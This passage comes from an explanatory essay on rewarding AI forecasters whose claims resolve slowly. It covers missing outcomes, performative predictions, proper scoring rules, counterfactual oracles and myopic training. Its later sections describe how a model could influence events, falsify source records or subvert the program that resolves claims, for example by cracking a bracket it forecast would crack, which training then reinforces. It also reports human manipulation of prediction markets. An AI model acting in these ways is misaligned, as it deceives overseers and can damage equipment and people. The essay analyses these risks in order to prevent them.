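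Suppose the engineer examines 1,000 brackets, fits 600 and rejects 400. Of the fitted brackets, 10% crack, while 40% of the rejected ones would have cracked. A model rewarded on the fitted brackets learns a crack rate of 10%, but the rate would be 22% if all the brackets were fitted. The difference may come from something the engineer noticed but did not write down, such as a dull sound when she tapped the metal. The model has only the written record, in which good and bad brackets may look the same. If the firm later lets the model choose, the model may accept many brackets that the engineer would have rejected.

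When the engineer follows the model's advice, outcomes show which brackets the model overrated, but not which it underrated. As long as she rejects every bracket the model rates poorly, those brackets produce no outcomes, so the model can keep underrating good brackets however much it is trained.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way to compare a model with human decision-makers despite these gaps, by using differences in how strict people are. Suppose the firm assigns brackets at random to two engineers. The lenient one fits 90 of every 100 and the strict one fits 60. The firm takes the lenient engineer's 90 brackets, whose outcomes it knows, and has the model remove the 30 it rates riskiest. The firm then compares how many of the remaining 60 cracked with how many of the strict engineer's 60 did.

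This comparison works even if the engineers noticed things missing from the written record. But both engineers need to receive similar brackets, and the method can't test a model that would fit more than 90 out of 100. It also tests only the model's choices and doesn't supply a reward for brackets nobody fitted.

The problem still matters as organisations consider giving AI systems a larger role in decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that high stakes make careful testing essential but also harder, because people are reluctant to let an unproven system decide. The test data therefore come from the same human decisions the system is supposed to improve.

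### Correcting for missing outcomes

The simplest correction is to score a claim only after its full deadline has passed, even if it came true early. At the end of year 5, the firm would use only the 1,000 claims from year 1, and 41% of them would be true. It would hold back the 905 later cracks it already knows about, some for another four years. This works if the firm can find out what happened to every bracket by its deadline. The model also learns from brackets at least five years old, so those brackets need to resemble the ones it will be asked about.

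The firm can use the newer claims sooner with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Statisticians call such unfinished records censored. The firm calculates how often intact brackets cracked during each year of service, rather than what share of claims came true.

| Year of service | Intact brackets at the start | Cracked during the year |
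|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | 500 |
| Second | 3,600 | 360 |
| Third | 2,430 | 243 |
| Fourth | 1,458 | 146 |
| Fifth | 656 | 66 |

The rate is 10% in every row, which gives the right five-year figure of 41%. The open claims now count as evidence because each covers at least a year in which a bracket did not crack.

This method can also produce a reward if the model states a separate probability of a crack for each year, assuming the bracket has survived until then, and the firm scores each one when that year ends. After two years without a crack, a model that gave 10% for each year has a total Brier penalty of 0.02. Cracks and survivals now take equally long to resolve, so honest reports have the best expected score, and the first reward arrives after one year instead of five.

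Survival analysis assumes that a bracket's risk is unrelated to when the firm stops observing it. If operators stop sending reports once a bracket starts to rattle, the firm will miss many cracks and underestimate the risk. The estimate for the fifth year also depends entirely on the oldest brackets, and the table won't show whether the alloy becomes brittle in its sixth year.

Another correction gives more weight to outcomes that are less likely to reach the firm. Suppose the firm has 100 brackets on land, of which 80 survive, and 100 at sea, of which 50 survive. It receives reports on 90% of those on land but only 30% of those at sea. Among the 120 reports, 72 + 15 = 87 show a survival, or 72.5%. The true rate is 65%. To correct this, the firm divides each count by the chance of receiving a report:

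72/0.9 + 15/0.3 = 80 + 50 = 130
130/200 = 65%

In training, the firm would multiply the reward-based update for each claim by the same weight, 1/0.9 or 1/0.3. Weighting requires the firm to know the chances of a report, 0.9 and 0.3, and it assumes that among brackets of the same type, cracked and intact ones are equally likely to be reported. It also makes the results noisier, since 30 reports from sea have to represent 100 brackets.

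Weighting fails if some outcomes cannot be recorded. In the audit after five years, a four-year-old claim could not have resolved as false, so there is no false result to give more weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the written record contains everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if every engineer rejects brackets with a certain flaw, the firm has no outcomes for those brackets.

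The paper proposes filling some of these gaps with the experts' judgement. If engineers consistently reject brackets with a certain flaw, and the firm believes this reflects real expertise, it can train the model as though those brackets had cracked. The model then learns something the engineers seem to know, but if they are all wrong, it learns their mistake, and no outcome will correct it.

A random sample requires weaker assumptions. A system like FutureWorld could pick 50 of its 178 unresolved questions by lot each day and pay someone to settle them. Suppose 40% of the retrieved outcomes are yes, but only 20% of those in the sample. The estimated share for all the questions is then:

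0.64 × 40% + 0.36 × 20% = 33%

Before the sample, the share could have been anywhere from 26% to 61%. After it, the missing questions add a standard error of about 2 percentage points. In training, each of the 50 sampled questions would count about 3.6 times, to also represent the questions that nobody settled.

This works even if the outcome affects whether a report goes missing, because the firm chose the sample at random. But the firm has to settle every question in the sample. If the investigator gives up on the hardest ones, the same bias returns on a smaller scale.

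The firm can do the same with rejected brackets by fitting a small random sample of them. This costs more than looking up an answer, since some of those brackets will crack. The firm could fit them only on pumps where a failure would do little harm, but if those pumps also carry lighter loads, the results will not show how the brackets would have done elsewhere.

### From claims that resolve to claims that don't

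None of these corrections helps with a claim that nobody can settle for 25 years, or ever. For such claims, the firm has to hope for what Christiano called transfer, meaning that what the model learned from other claims carries over.

Some of what models learn from forecasting carries over to other subjects. After Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B on news questions, it was better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam questions. The researchers suggest that developers could use the model's improved probabilities to make it answer "I do not know" when it gives its own answer less than a 10% chance of being right.

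This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than facts about the news. But people already know the answers to these exam questions, so the result does not show that the model's probabilities are right for the distant future. Calibration also transfers more easily than knowledge. An overconfident model can become better calibrated on many subjects just by lowering all its probabilities, without getting any better at telling a strong bracket from a weak one.

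Forecasting skill did not always carry over, even between types of question. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained a model on 20,000 questions with open answers, and it did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions brought little improvement on open ones. One reason may be that a question such as "Who will be confirmed as prime minister?" assumes that someone will be. Such questions train the model to choose between candidates, but not to judge whether the vote will happen. FutureWorld's models, by contrast, improved on question types they had not trained on.

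Evidence about longer horizons is thinner. On OpenForecaster's test questions, accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from May to August 2025, but the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one throughout. Paleka and colleagues caution that success over short periods may not predict success over long ones. They also warn that a model trained on events in date order practises forecasting only a short way ahead, because each update teaches it about events just before the next question.

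For events up to 2028, Chandak and his co-authors could check only whether predictions were consistent, for example whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. They measured contradictions in two ways, one based on how much a trader could profit from them and the other on a statistical test. The table shows how training changed each measure. Negative numbers mean fewer contradictions.

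| Check | Trading measure | Statistical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two events both happening | −75% | −42% |
| One event implying another | −67% | −39% |
| The same question reworded | −33% | −17% |
| At least one of two events happening | −12% | +28% |
| An event and its opposite | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks combined | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text reports overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but its detailed results give 15% and 4%, as does *OpenForecaster*, the team's own summary. The model became less consistent on the simplest check, which compares its answers about an event and its opposite. An engineer who asks whether a bracket will survive until 2028 and then whether it will crack by then may get answers that conflict more than before.

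Inconsistency proves that a forecaster is wrong somewhere. If the model gives the bracket a 70% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of cracking, the two errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points. But answers of 90% and 10% are consistent whatever the true chance is. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the alloy never corrodes can answer every question about it consistently.

According to Chandak and colleagues, earlier work found a strong correlation between how consistent a model's forecasts are and how accurate they are. But researchers can measure that correlation only on questions that have resolved, so using it to judge forecasts for 2028 assumes that it also holds over longer periods. Training a model directly for consistency might also weaken the correlation, since the model can learn to make its answers agree without making them more accurate.

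### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports a rare direct test of long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, researchers asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022.

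Specialists on nuclear weapons did better than generalists on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, they also clearly beat a formula that always predicted the average rate of change, even though the formula used the actual rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance, and both groups beat the formula.

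Forecasts became less accurate as the horizon grew, and the error increased 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, the subject where specialists had an advantage over short periods. If accuracy generally lasted longer on subjects where specialists had this advantage, a firm could use claims that resolve soon to work out which kinds of long-term claims to trust. But the study covers only two subjects, which is far too few to establish a general pattern.

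The specialists' advantage also depends heavily on three countries, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. There were 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. They gave quick answers on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they say the period was calm.

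They also checked consistency over time. If the chance of an event in one period is f and the risk stays the same, the chance that it happens within T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance within five years should therefore give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Most people who started at 10% or more did not raise their later forecasts enough. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were the most accurate, but specialists as a group were not significantly more consistent than generalists.

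In 1997, the researchers also asked how likely someone was to use nuclear weapons in combat in the next 25 years. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 11%, and the others gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used them in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others, so the comparison depends on a single outcome.

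Their forecasts for the next 50 and 100 years will not resolve until 2047 and 2097. Trusting the group that has done better so far would barely change the estimates, because the two groups gave almost the same answers, 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100 years.

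## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast about a bracket can affect whether the bracket survives, because the engineer reads it and acts on it, whereas an expert's answer to a survey in 1988 could hardly affect whether a country later built a nuclear weapon. If the model gives a bracket a 10% chance of surviving, the engineer may halve the load on it. If that prevents a failure, the model's warning gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible.

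A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. The bracket warning defeated itself, but other predictions help bring about what they predict. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of a forecast of high inflation, which leads people to buy goods early and so pushes prices up. Levmore (2026) points out in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that it is often hard to know beforehand whether a prediction will make its outcome more or less likely. He adds that a teacher who often warns students that they will fail, and then sees them pass, gets a reputation for crying wolf.

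The theory of proper scoring rules assumes that none of this happens. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which states that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. The formula for the expected Brier score shows why this matters:

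(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the error in the report p. The second is the uncertainty in the event, which is largest when its probability q is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. If the report changes q, the model can improve its score by making the event more predictable as well as by reducing its error.

### A false report that earns a better score

Suppose the claim is that the alloy's supplier will still be in business in two years. Customers read the forecast before placing their orders, so a report of p makes the supplier's chance of survival 0.2 + 0.7p. An accurate report has to equal the probability it produces:

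p = 0.2 + 0.7p
p = 2/3

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The table compares it with some other reports. Lower scores are better.

| Report | Probability it produces | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.375 | 0.46 | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.256 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
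| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

A report of 1 scores best, although it overstates the supplier's chances by 10 percentage points. Even a report of 0, which understates them by 20 points, scores better than the accurate report.

The model can learn this without understanding it. Suppose it reports 0.60 for some suppliers and 0.75 for others just like them, and the firm publishes every report. The lower reports get an average score of 0.236 and the higher ones 0.200, where lower is better, so training that compares these scores will push the reports up.

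Sometimes no accurate report exists. In a simplified example from Boeken et al., policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. Cases are always low with distancing and always high without it, so a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it. The best-scoring report is exactly 50%, even though the outcome is certain as soon as the forecast appears. If the probability of the outcome changes smoothly with the report, rather than jumping at a threshold, there is always at least one fixed point, meaning a report that matches the probability it produces.

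### How far the best report strays from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the supplier example is not unusual. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a situation where only one report is accurate but another scores better. They also prove that if a prediction's influence on the outcome varies smoothly and is picked at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate, except perhaps when it is 0 or 1.

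They then limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no claim under the Brier score, suppose that raising the report by one point raises the probability by a points. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives:

p − q = a(p − ½)

Reports therefore drift away from 50%, and they drift further as the influence grows. If a report of p makes the probability 0.81 + 0.1p, the accurate report is 0.9, but the best-scoring one is 0.95, which produces a probability of 0.905. This improves the score only slightly, from 0.090 to 0.088. A firm that tried the two reports on separate claims would need more than 100,000 claims for each to detect the difference reliably, so a firm with a few hundred brackets probably couldn't tell so weak an incentive from luck. When a exceeds ½, as it does for the supplier, the formula no longer gives the best report, which is always 0 or 1.

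Claims with more possible outcomes have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes and about 950 randomly chosen patterns of influence. The best-scoring report was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors.

A different scoring rule can shrink the error when there are only two outcomes. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use raises the stakes exponentially as the report rises. In a simple version, the expected reward for reporting p is:

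e^(Kp) × (1/K + q − p)

This rule is proper for any positive K, and the error in the best report is a/K. For the supplier, the best report with K = 14 is 0.83, which produces a probability of 0.78. With K = 70, the best report is 0.70, which produces a probability of 0.69.

The drawback is that the rule weights some claims far more heavily than others. With K = 14, it penalizes a small mistake about an event with a two-thirds chance ten times as much as the same mistake about an event with an even chance. With K = 70, the penalty is over 100,000 times as large, so a model would learn almost nothing about the even-chance events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the trainer likes.

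Chan tries adding an audit that penalizes a report more the further it is from the true probability. In the supplier example, suppose the penalty is w times the squared distance from 2/3. If w is 0.75 or less, the best report is still 1. It falls to 0.71 when w is 3 and to 0.68 when w is 12, but never reaches 2/3. A squared penalty is almost flat near the truth, so a small exaggeration adds almost no penalty, but it already raises the expected score by making the event more predictable. Chan proves that every strictly proper rule has this problem, however large the penalty, unless the true probability is 0, ½ or 1.

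The rules that work in Chan's model pay the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens. The forecaster can then affect only the audit, so it reports honestly. But an auditor who can measure how far a report is from the true probability has little need for a forecaster, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

Another problem is that Chan counts a forecast as honest if it reports the probability that held before the forecast came out, even if publishing it changes that probability. One of Chan's models describes elections, where supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win may stay at home. In that model, Chan's safe rules would reward a forecast of 90% even though publishing it lowers the candidate's chance from 90% to about 64%.

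### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Even a perfectly accurate forecast can do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, and a report of p makes the probability:

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The accurate reports are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The bank's customers would much prefer 0.1, but 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same expected Brier score, 0.09, because both leave the same uncertainty about whether a run will happen. A report of 1 earns the best expected score, 0.054, because it makes a run about 95% likely.

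The exponential rule does no better here, because it favours the highest accurate report, and at that report a run is likely. The newspaper could reverse this by asking for the probability of no run, but someone would have to notice that the wording of the question affects whether the bank survives.

Another approach is to stop the training algorithm from giving the model credit for influencing the outcome. The trainer publishes a report, observes how often the event happens, and moves the next report to that frequency, as though the report had no effect on it. Starting from 0.5, the reports in the supplier example would move to 0.55, 0.585 and 0.61, and settle at 2/3. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several standard learning methods of this kind end up at or near a fixed point under suitable conditions.

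These methods don't aim for any particular fixed point. In the bank example, a first report of 0.5 leads down to 0.1, and a first report of 0.7 leads up to 0.9. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, describes how a predictor could reach a fixed point by accident. Operators keep asking it the same question, and it takes its previous answer into account each time, until its answer stops changing. The methods are also slow when outcomes take years to arrive. Every round needs a new set of outcomes, so with two-year claims it would take 20 years to move the supplier report from 0.5 to 0.66.

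GRPO may have a similar effect, because it compares attempts that share one outcome. If the firm publishes one of them and this makes the outcome more predictable, every attempt's reward rises, and so does the average, so the gain cancels out. Training then mostly pushes the model towards the probability that the published report produced. PPO estimates its baseline separately, so this gain would not cancel. These conclusions follow from the formulas and still need an experiment with published forecasts to confirm them.

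### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest breaking the link between influence and reward. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and they call their design a counterfactual oracle. In the bracket example, it would work like this:

1. The model reports a bracket's chance of survival.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the report.
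3. If the draw doesn't hide it, the model gets a reward of zero, and the engineer then reads the report.
4. If the draw hides it, nobody ever reads it. A program stores the report, waits for the outcome and calculates the reward with a proper scoring rule.

Only hidden reports earn a reward, and a hidden report can't affect the bracket. The model therefore does best by reporting the bracket's chance of surviving if nobody reads the report. It has to give this answer every time because it can't predict which reports the draw will hide.

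Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed profit. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted amount. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast earns 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The only accurate public forecast for that company is 10.5, but training did not push the network toward it.

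The mismatch is harmless when the forecast is a warning. An engineer wants to know whether a bracket will crack if she does nothing, so she can prevent it. But an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn gets the wrong number from the same kind of forecast.

The design also makes outcomes scarcer. If the draw hides one report in twenty, the firm needs 6,800 claims to collect the 340 outcomes needed to distinguish a report of 0.7 from one of 0.8. The engineer has to manage without the forecast whenever a report is hidden, and some hidden reports will be warnings about brackets that then crack. She can't ask another model instead because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke explain, the first model might expect this and predict a world in which she reads the second model's answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody also has to give the treatment in the hidden cases,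 or there will be no outcome to score.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which answers are hidden only in an imagined world that the system uses to choose its answer. Users see every real answer, so nobody misses a warning. But the firm then never observes what happens when an answer stays hidden, so it has to trust the system's model of that world. The same paper warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answers may choose wording that makes its prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. For the brackets, the firm could show the engineer only the probability, without the pages of argument, which would remove some of the model's influence but also any useful explanation.

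### A separate forecast for each choice

The engineer could instead ask what will happen under each decision she might make. Boeken and colleagues call the answer a conditional forecast. Suppose she is choosing between alloys A and B, and the model reports a chance of survival for each. If the forecast can affect the bracket only through her choice of alloy, the actual chance for each alloy is the same whatever the model reports, so an accurate forecast always exists. The condition fails if, for example, a low reported chance also leads operators to run the pump more gently.

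Scoring these forecasts is harder because only the alloy the engineer chooses produces an outcome. Boeken and colleagues give an example that applies directly here. Suppose alloy A has a 50% chance of surviving, alloy B has a 25% chance, and the engineer uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the model reports the true probabilities, she chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports 20% for A and 25% for B, she chooses B, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The forecast for B is accurate and nobody tests the false forecast for A, so the model scores better while the firm gets brackets that survive half as often.

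Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, because the rules don't account for how the forecast affects the choice. They also propose two ways around the problem.

The first rewards the model mainly for the result that the engineer wants. Suppose it gets 1 point if the bracket survives, plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). It then averages 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 points if it is honest about the alloys, and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 if it tells the lie. This works if the engineer always chooses the option with the best forecast and the firm knows roughly how much the options differ, so that it can keep the accuracy bonus smaller than that difference. The drawback is that the model's reward now depends directly on whether the bracket survives, which matters if the model can do more than make forecasts.

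The other solution removes the reward for choosing a predictable option. If n brackets of the chosen alloy have a survival rate of s, and the model reported f, the firm charges it:

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for luck, so the penalty averages (q − f)², where q is the true chance. An honest forecast therefore has an average penalty of zero, whichever alloy the engineer chooses. The formula also works for the supplier example if one published report covers many similar suppliers. Reporting 2/3 then gives an average penalty of 0, and reporting 1 gives 0.01. The formula needs at least two outcomes for each option the engineer uses, so it can't score a forecast about a single event. The model no longer gains from a false forecast about the alloy she rejects, but it has no particular incentive to forecast that alloy accurately either.

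To give the model such a reason, the firm has to use the rejected alloy sometimes. Suppose the engineer follows the forecast for 90% of brackets and uses the other alloy for a random 10%. The firm then weights the scores as it weighted the patchy inspection reports, dividing each score by the probability of using that alloy (0.9 or 0.1). The expected total becomes the sum of the scores for both alloys, so the lie about A raises it from 0.44 to 0.53, which is worse. However, one bracket in ten then uses the alloy that looks worse, and the rewards become noisier.

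### Making forecasters compete

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) takes a different route. According to Boeken and colleagues, it has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, in which one can gain only what the others lose. The simplest game of this kind has two models and pays each the difference between its rival's Brier score and its own. If they report p₁ and p₂, the first model's expected reward is:

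(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The term for the event's own uncertainty drops out because both models predict the same event. Making the event more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

Suppose both models forecast the supplier's survival, and customers respond to the average of the two reports. If one model honestly reports 2/3 and the other reports 1, the average is 5/6 and the supplier's chance of survival becomes 0.78. The honest model is off by 0.12 and the other by 0.22, so the honest model wins. Against a rival that reports 2/3, the best report is also 2/3.

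Competition can also expose the lie about alloy A. If both models report 20% for A and 25% for B, they tie. If one instead reports the true 50% for A, the average for A rises to 35%, the engineer chooses A, and the truthful model wins by 0.09.

The firm has to pay for two models, and they need to be able to correct each other. Two copies with the same training may share the same mistakes, and neither will lose points for them. They might also learn to give the same false report over many rounds, because a tie carries no penalty, although each could score higher in any single round by abandoning it. Competition also doesn't determine which fixed point the models reach. If both newspaper models report a 90% chance of a bank run, both are accurate and neither gains by changing its report slightly.

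Prediction markets work in a related way. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market settles close to a fixed point if each trader has little effect on the price, because such traders can profit only by being right about what will happen.

### Training on events that have already happened

When a model trains on settled questions, it can't earn a higher reward by influencing the event, because the event is already over. Opinions differ on whether this removes the incentive to influence events or only the model's opportunity to learn about that incentive. That opportunity could return once people start acting on the model's forecasts.

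On one view, such a model only ever learns to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) classifies the incentive as absent when a model learns from a fixed set of independent examples. Researchers often call such learners myopic, meaning that they improve each answer without regard to some of its effects. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* compares several ways of describing the idea, including "stop-gradients", which tell a training algorithm to treat a quantity as fixed.

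Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about the opposite worry. A company builds a machine to minimise its prediction errors, and people begin to suspect that it will do so partly through self-fulfilling prophecies. The story also describes what might happen if the machine's parts compete like traders in a market. A trader profits most by foreseeing something that surprises everyone else, so a part could gain by predicting a surprising event and then causing it.

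The machine in the story is meant to reduce its errors over the long run, whereas training on settled questions rewards each answer separately. But that training could still produce a model that influences outcomes to make its forecasts accurate. One model might report its prediction of what will happen, while another might choose whichever report will end up most accurate, even if the report becomes accurate by changing the outcome. On settled questions, both would give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They would differ only after training, when someone acts on a forecast. The reason to expect the first model is that it is simpler, since it doesn't need to represent the effects of its own reports. That is plausible for a small forecaster, but less reassuring for a large language model that has already learned how people react to forecasts.

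Krueger and colleagues studied how an incentive can affect a learner under one training method but not under another. In one test, a simple learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so it should always predict zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now in return for a smaller one later. Ordinary training, which adjusts each prediction using only that prediction's error, almost never led the learner to make this trade.

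The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often sacrificed accuracy to make the next number predictable, especially in large populations. The scoring formula hadn't changed, but learners that had made their later numbers easier to predict scored better, so they were more likely to be copied.

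A second test used a game in which a learner could gain half a point now but lose a whole point in the next round. The researchers wanted it to consider only the current round. Population-based training again often led it to plan ahead. Q-learning, a standard method, did the same in three of five runs, without any copying between learners. Moving learners between environments, so that when one gave up half a point another got the benefit, largely fixed the problem in both tests. It did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests shift faster and further.

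These learners were tiny compared with a language model, and the tests made influence easy to discover. The tests also concerned effects on later predictions, but the engineer who acts on a forecast affects the outcome that decides that forecast's own reward. So if the firm trains on live claims, even a method that ignores later predictions can reward influence.

A firm could bring the incentive back without live training. Suppose it trains two models on settled questions, then has each forecast a different group of suppliers for two years. One reports 2/3 and the other reports 1, and customers read both. Their Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.10, so the firm keeps the second model, which has the better score even though its reports were wrong. The firm could avoid this by having both models forecast the same suppliers, so that they share the same outcomes. Krueger and colleagues call relying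 on training away from live events potentially brittle, because developers who don't know what is hiding the incentive may reveal it with a change that looks harmless.

A forecast can also change events for the worse even when the model has no incentive to influence them. Krueger and colleagues recall a model trained on hospital records that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than others, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively and they had done well. A doctor who relied on the forecast and gave them less care would have raised their risk and made the forecast false.

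## Acting on the outcome or on its record

A published forecast can change an outcome only if somebody reads it and responds. A model that can take actions of its own doesn't need a reader. Suppose the firm lets the model that forecasts its brackets also run the pumps and file the maintenance records. The model has given one bracket a 90% chance of surviving, and the bracket is starting to fail. The model could protect its reward by interfering with any of three targets:

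- The event is what happens to the bracket. The model could slow the pump so that the bracket lasts until the inspection.
- The source is whatever reports the event, in this case the inspector's written finding. The model could alter the finding in the firm's files.
- The resolver reads the source and decides how the claim turned out. If the resolver is a program, the model could add a line to the file that makes the program misread "crack" as "no crack".

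Slowing the pump at least keeps the bracket intact, while the other two leave a cracked bracket in service and recorded as sound. But interfering with the event can be just as harmful, because a model that has forecast a crack gains by causing one, and breaking a bracket is usually easier than keeping it intact.

### How much a model can gain

Once the firm has stored a forecast of p that the bracket will survive, turning a crack into a survival raises the Brier reward from −p² to −(1 − p)². The model gains:

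p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

The gain is 0.8 for a forecast of 0.9 and zero for a forecast of 0.5, so the incentive is strongest when a confident forecast is about to prove wrong.

A model can also plan the interference first and choose its forecast to match. Suppose a bracket has a 1% chance of cracking. Three of the model's four attempts honestly report 0.01, while the fourth reports 0.99 and then issues commands that crack the bracket. Because all four attempts share one outcome, the honest ones each score −0.98 and the fourth scores almost zero. Under GRPO, which compares each attempt with the group's average, the fourth has an advantage of +0.74, so training reinforces both its forecast and the commands that broke the bracket. The gain from a published forecast's influence can largely cancel out within a group, but this gain does not, because only the fourth attempt's forecast accounted for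 the damage.

A longer horizon gives the model more opportunities to interfere unnoticed. If one comes up in 2% of months, independently of other months, the chance of at least one over two years is 38%. How strongly training rewards the model for using these opportunities depends on what the firm saves as the attempt. If the attempt ends with the forecast, the reward doesn't directly reinforce anything the model does to the pump later. If it covers two years of running the pump, the reward reinforces everything the model did in that time. Even when the attempt ends with the forecast, a model that has come to aim at high scores might interfere later.

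Small events are the most vulnerable to manipulation, because they are easy to change and a scoring rule gives them the same weight as large ones. A correct forecast of one word in a speech earns as much as a correct forecast of an election. By contrast, people who bet on trivial events can win only a limited amount, since few others put much money on the other side.

### What people have done for money

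Prediction markets pay people when a claim resolves, so they offer some evidence of what delayed rewards encourage. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended its quarterly earnings call by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users of Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during the call. Armstrong made the bets on those words come true by changing the event itself, so an accurate transcript would confirm the result.

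Polymarket users bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Under Polymarket's contract, the answer was yes if any part of a certain intersection was red on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, even if Russia later lost the intersection. Shortly before the market resolved, someone at the institute edited the map to show a Russian advance there, and the edit was gone by the next morning. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that Russia had not taken the town, that some bettors stood to make as much as 33,000%, and that Polymarket paid the winners.

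The Institute for the Study of War apologised for what it called an unauthorised edit in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). It also removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that it had fired him. Nobody has publicly shown that he bet on the market. The institute said it had never agreed to let anyone settle bets with its maps.

In a similar case in Paris, Polymarket settled bets on the city's daily high using a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 April 2026, the reading jumped to 22°C in the evening after an afternoon that averaged 18°C, and a user won $14,000 (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, 2026). On 15 April it jumped again, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity plunged. No other station in the area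 recorded the spike. A trader who had staked $119 made a profit of $21,398 (NPR, *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, 2026).

Weather enthusiasts suggested that someone used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer on the sensor, but investigators have not confirmed the cause. The French weather service filed a complaint with the airport police. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, but did not reverse the payouts. According to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), critics argue that the switch is meaningless because the bets still depend on a single provider. The anomalous readings could also have harmed people who had not bet. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* notes that the airport needs the readings to operate safely. One of the meteorologists who reported the anomaly was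 watching the sensor because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out based on its readings.

### Threats to a journalist, and votes on the truth

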